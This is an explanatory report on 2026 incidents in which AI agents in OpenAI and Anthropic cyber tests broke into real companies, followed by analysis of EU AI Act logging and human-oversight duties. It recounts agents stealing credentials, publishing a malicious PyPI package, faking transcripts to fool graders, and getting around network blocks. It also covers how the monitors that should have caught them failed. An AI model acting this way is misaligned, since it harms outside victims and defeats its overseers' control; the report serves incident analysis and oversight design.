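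The June 27 alert therefore reached people two weeks before the attack, and they understood much of it. Stopping that one test might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on July 7 or later. Pausing all such tests until somebody had properly investigated the message board would have prevented those runs. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the message board's significance at the time, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

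### What a 30-minute limit would have changed

On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, an alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role in the attack. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took over the machine running Artifactory and created a new administrator account.

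OpenAI has since told staff that it expects them to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On July 19, this would have meant a pause at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The pause would have worked only if staff had known which runs to stop, and OpenAI didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later.

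The same limit would have been too slow to stop the first theft from Hugging Face, which only a block could have prevented. On July 11 at 04:38 UTC, an agent got some internal settings from a Hugging Face server, and by 05:04, 26 minutes later, stolen credentials were on the message board. But the agents didn't run their own commands on a Hugging Face server until 16:07, so a pause that morning in response to an alert would probably have prevented most of what followed, including the download of four private code repositories.

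A block also works only if it covers the route the agent takes. OpenAI's network controls refused one agent's attempt to reach the internet on July 9, but the agent then got out through Artifactory. The retailer has the same coverage problem with its agent's scripts.

### Matching two sets of logs

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut off the attackers on July 13 and published a notice on July 16. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's logs were detailed enough to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that the company still didn't know which model was responsible.

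Reading those logs was difficult. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the guardrails on some providers' models could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. So Hugging Face ran GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company. A company that plans to investigate its logs with an outside AI service should check beforehand that the service will accept them.

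OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. The agents' connection to the attack emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its own investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

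Hugging Face recorded the damage, and OpenAI's records showed which agents had caused it. The companies identified the agents by comparing credentials and addresses that appeared in both sets of records. If the retailer's records leave out the addresses and accounts an agent uses, an outside victim will have little to compare with its own logs.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined the attack with help from Redwood Research. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

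The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so METR could also study their motives. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. According to METR, these agents wanted to trick the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Even with the agents' reasoning on record, OpenAI's investigation reached a somewhat different conclusion, that the agents were trying to find the solutions online.

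The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, that showed one command where the agent had run another. All of these falsifications were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR's automated search missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher, and subtler falsification would be harder to find.

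OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only changes to entries already stored. METR found no successful changes of that kind. A hash chain would not have exposed the entries in METR's finding, because they were false from the start.

METR checked how complete its transcripts were by taking 100 random messages from the message board and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this check and the gaps it found in the transcripts, METR estimated that it had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but can't rule it out.

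The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A timestamp on every tool call would have made this work unnecessary.

Nobody could have read so much material by hand in six days, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. One of these analysis agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis agents misled it deliberately.

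OpenAI also set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR reports no important redactions beyond those it marks. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so no independent party has confirmed OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

### Months of unread transcripts at Anthropic

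Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started the search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified the three victims on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything.

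The transcripts contained evidence of the incidents, but before the incidents Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. Once somebody searched for the incidents, finding them took one day. An outside company had built the tests, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, although according to their instructions the agents had no internet access.

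A block would have helped most in the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. A person reviewing the log the next morning could not have prevented those installations. But the agent had first spent considerable effort getting an email address to register with PyPI, so a prompt alert at that stage might have been enough.

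In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the third incident, an internal research model broke into a company's systems but stopped when it identified them as real. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would have left time to respond to an early alert.

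The first search also missed a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Because the initial scan looked only for internet access, it could have missed serious harm inside Anthropic's own systems.

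### A corrected explanation

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to operational mistakes. Its agents had written that they believed they were in a simulation, and the company largely accepted this. In its September 9 alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements about their own beliefs.

Anthropic changed its view after tests much like the one suggested for the retailer's suspicious complaint. It restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on in much the same way, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model single tool results without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic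 now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward continuing its task.

The tests also made the research model's decision to stop look less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. The original transcript was accurate, but it was a poor guide to what the model would usually do.

### How long detection took

The ranges in this table reflect cases where Anthropic gives only the month.

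| What the agents did | Date | Who noticed, and when | Public disclosure | From action to detection | From action to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of OpenAI's Artifactory | June 26 | OpenAI, July 5 (first alert June 27) | By August 26 | 9 days | Up to 61 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | July 16 | At most 2 days | 5 days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI's agents | July 11 | OpenAI, July 20 | July 21 | 9 days | 10 days |
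| Anthropic's first three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, July 24 | July 30 | 85 to 114 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | September 9 | 182 to 242 days | 221 to 251 days |

Most of the delay in disclosing the break-ins at outside organizations came before the companies detected them. OpenAI went public one day after it recognized its agents' role, and Anthropic took six days for its first three incidents. Reading the logs sooner would have shortened these delays, but a legal deadline that starts only when a company discovers an incident would have made little difference.

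### What the laboratories changed

Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had learned that checking one action at a time was not enough for agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around its restrictions in several steps, each of which could look acceptable. In another case, the model had instructions to post a result only to the company's Slack but also published it on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and built on it.

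OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. It published this account on July 20, the day it connected its agents with Hugging Face. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap. Both companies paid less attention to agents in tests, where they had deliberately removed safeguards.

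The measures they now describe differ in whether they can stop an agent:

| Measure | When it checks | Whom it alerts | Whether it stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents | During the session, across all actions so far | The user | Can pause the session until the user decides |
| OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning in training and tests | As the work proceeds | Security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes; around the clock for severe cases | Not by itself; staff can end the run |
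| OpenAI's auto-review for coding agents | Before calls that need extra permissions | The user, when it asks for confirmation | Can block the call |
| Anthropic's real-time classifier for tests | Before the tool call runs | A member of staff | Blocks the call and ends the task |
| Anthropic's offline monitoring | Afterwards | Not specified | No |

OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Without that software, the second measure in the table depends on a person making the right decision, as the response to the June 27 alert did.

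When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the new real-time monitors reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. The offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because their input included the agent's reasoning, which led them to classify the environment as simulated. This is another reason to keep the agent's explanation out of the inputs to a verdict.

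OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with its new monitor in place. It gives no numbers but reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the agent could reach on its machine, but it timed out and did nothing. The attempted effect was not minor, so a severity rating should state whether it measures the attempted or the actual effect.

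Both companies were testing their own products and knew what they were looking for. The results are good evidence that the new monitors can recognize incidents similar to past ones, but little evidence about new kinds of incident or false alarms. OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions since. At Anthropic, people sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so a better detector is not enough if reviewers don't trust it.

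### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

Disclosed incidents are a selected sample. OpenAI used information from Hugging Face to make the connection to its own agents, and Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had gone public. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, the other incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern.

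Larger collections are selective too. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from METR's own tests, chosen as the most interesting from a larger number, and 24 from public sources. Anthropic's reports on its models account for 21 of the 24 public cases, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its agents misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers.

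The sample also makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out break-ins that nobody has found yet. An undiscovered break-in from January would already have a longer delay than any in the table. All of the break-ins in the table happened during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so we can't use them to estimate how often an ordinary customer-service agent would do something similar.

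## What do laws and standards require to be recorded or stopped?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs and to let people stop them. High-risk systems fall into two groups. The Act's Annex III covers stand-alone systems for certain uses. The National Law Review's examples are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI inside products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

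The retailer's agent handles complaints and sends email, so it is probably not high-risk. But if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in installments, that would be close to credit assessment, and both duties could apply.

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A retailer that built its own agent would be both.

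### What Article 12 leaves open

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation at the deployer.

Article 12 sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the choice of fields is open. An entry doesn't have to name the governing policy, its version, the verdict or the mode. The article also has no rule on tamper-evidence or on whether an action must be recorded before it runs.

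A company could therefore argue that an ordinary debugging log is enough. This argument is weak for the customer email, because a log that can't distinguish 40 customer records from a product brochure does little to help identify a risk. But this objection relies on the purposes of Article 12 rather than on any field the article requires.

Interpretations of Article 12 differ a lot. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* turns it into engineering tasks, such as logging the model's inputs to find those that cause unwanted behavior. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The retailer's missing approval is a failure of this kind. But Article 12 doesn't mention roles or delegation,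 so a company can't be sure a regulator would read it this way.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, is more specific. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The system is checked against that purpose rather than the deployer's own policy, but the purpose includes the conditions of use in the provider's instructions. If those instructions forbid sending customer records outside the company without approval, the logs presumably have to show whether the agent complied.

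The draft also treats the absence of an expected change as an event. A missing approval could therefore count as an event, which supports recording "none found" instead of leaving the field empty.

### The ability to stop

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to monitor it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

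Logs help with monitoring, but they can't override, reverse or interrupt an agent's actions. A company that keeps perfect logs but has no way to halt its agent would comply with Article 12 and probably violate Article 14.

Automatic blocking doesn't satisfy Article 14 by itself either. A gateway in enforce mode can refuse an email, but the article requires that a person be able to intervene. It doesn't require a person to approve each action, except for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. This works like a "require approval" verdict in enforce mode. The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

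Observe mode with a working stop button could therefore be lawful for many high-risk systems. It would be hard to defend for the email, because oversight has to match the risk and the gateway forwards the 40 records within a second, which leaves a person almost no time to press the button.

A company might find some support in prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight, for arguing that reading logs afterwards is also a form of oversight. The draft's contents, which the German standards body DIN (2026) has published, include retrospective review as a category of oversight measure, alongside intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. But the draft also has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving the system to a safe state. Another clause covers cases where people can't technically intervene in real time, which will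 often be true of agents.

Halting the language model alone may not put an agent in a "safe state". In the sample record, the email tool queued the message at 10:02:08 and the recipient's server accepted it at 10:02:11. If someone had halted only the model in those three seconds, the email would still have gone out. A useful stop button would also cancel queued messages and end any scripts the agent had started. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that standards for testing compliance with oversight requirements were still in development.

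What a log shows can also require a company to stop using an agent. According to the German technical association VDE, deployers must suspend use of a high-risk system if risks or malfunctions arise. If an employee reads the entry about the 40 records and sees that the agent could do the same again, the retailer may have to suspend the agent, whatever mode the gateway is in.

### The new dates

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them:

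| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. Many articles and papers written before the change give the old date of August 2026, so a company should check when any compliance guide it uses was written.

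The standards are still unfinished. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The international standard supplies the technical detail, and the European one connects it to the Act. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, lists May 30, 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1. If that date holds, companies would have about six months before the first deadline.

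Following a European standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the corresponding legal requirements only after the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, so a draft doesn't have this effect. The human-oversight draft is even further behind, as its DIN enquiry period runs until October 7, 2026.

Older guidance can also point readers to the wrong standard. In December 2025, Spain's AI agency AESIA (2025) still said that prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The current draft covers only logging, and human oversight has moved to part 3.

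### What a log entry has to contain

The US has an older and more concrete list in AU-3, the control on the content of audit records in NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* gives its six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The control applies to computer systems in general, not specifically to agents. Another control, AU-5, covers failures of the logging itself.

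For ISO/IEC 24970, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes the fields in the draft from late 2025, which the final draft may have changed. The three lists compare as follows:

| Information | AI Act, Article 12 | ISO/IEC 24970 draft, per VDE | NIST AU-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Biometric identification only | Required | Required |
| What happened | Relevant events, not defined further | Error details, severity and impact | Type of event |
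| Place or component | Not specified | Component identifiers | Where the event occurred, and its source |
| People | Biometric identification only | User IDs, where privacy permits | Identities of those involved |
| Outcome | Not specified | Failed operation, retries, escalation and recovery | Required |
| Governing policy | Not specified | Not in the summary | Optional |

No column lists the governing policy as a required field. AU-3 comes closest, with an enhancement that lets an organization choose additional information to record. CSF Tools' *AU-3(1)* gives access-control rules as an example. The retailer could choose to record its email rule, but it could also choose something else.

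The "outcome" in AU-3 can mislead in observe mode. According to STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, it covers whether an event succeeded or failed and results specific to the event. For the customer email, the correct outcome is "success", even though the email broke a rule.

The fields in VDE's summary of the ISO draft mostly describe errors, and the email was technically not an error because all the software worked correctly. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* has other triggers for logging, including user requests and their outcomes, possible attacks and human oversight. The email would most likely be logged under one of these.

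The draft's introduction also says that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. An observe-mode trial is a good time to find out. If the employees who judge flagged emails keep having to look up the same fact elsewhere, the retailer should add a log field for it before turning on blocking.

### Keeping logs without keeping everything

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26, in the version from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If a vendor runs the gateway and keeps its logs, the retailer should make sure the vendor contract gives it access to them.

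Six months may be too short a time to keep the log entry for the email. Under prEN 18229-1, if a hazardous situation can cause irreversible harm, the company has to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, so a leaked customer list plausibly counts. A customer might discover a year later that somebody had used her details for fraud. If the retailer had deleted the entry after six months, it could no longer connect the fraud to the email.

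The GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, by contrast, lets companies collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and keep it only as long as they need it. Article 19 of the EU AI Act allows logs to be kept for less than six months if other law, particularly data-protection law, requires it. At 20 actions a second, the retailer's agents would generate over 300 million log entries in six months.

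Leaving message contents out of those entries reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Open Security Architecture warns that an audit trail can reveal personal information through patterns and times of use. The retailer's log, for instance, shows when the support lead approved emails and how quickly. A privacy enhancement to AU-3 therefore limits personal information in audit records to the elements identified in an organization's privacy risk assessment. According to VDE's summary, the ISO draft also restricts long-term storage to logs that a company needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

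A single retention period for the whole record would serve neither aim well. The retailer could keep the policy fields, the verdict and the stages for at least six months, since they contain little customer data. It can keep the 30-day limit on the attachment, provided it also keeps the list of affected customers for as long as one of them might suffer harm. It is legally uncertain whether the stored attachment counts as part of the "automatically generated" log. If an authority decided that it does, 30 days would be too short unless data-protection law justified the earlier deletion.

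### Testing the customer-email record

The sample record contains all six items of AU-3. It also includes the rule that applied, which is optional under AU-3. Compared with VDE's summary of the ISO draft, it lacks a severity rating and doesn't show whether anyone received an alert. Both are worth adding. The time of the alert would help an auditor judge whether a person had a realistic chance to intervene.

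The record is good evidence for Article 12 but can't be sufficient, because the duty applies to the whole system over its lifetime. The gateway made the entry automatically, and the entry helps to identify a risk. But according to the retailer's coverage statement, the gateway doesn't detect network connections that the agent's scripts open. The retailer also needs entries about changes to the agent. The record gives the agent's version as 3.4 but doesn't show whether that version was the first that could approve installments, so a reader would have to check another log.

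Compliance with Articles 19 and 26 depends on what the retailer does with the record afterwards. The sample sets a deletion date only for the attachment, so the retailer would still need to set a retention period of at least six months for the rest of the record.

The record doesn't satisfy the intervention requirements of Article 14. It shows that the gateway forwarded the email unchanged and that nobody tried to reverse it. Enforce mode would have let a manager control that action, but the retailer would still need a way to halt the agent as a whole, such as a control that withdraws its access to the email tool and cancels any queued messages. It would also need an employee with the authority to use that control at 10:02 on a Monday morning.
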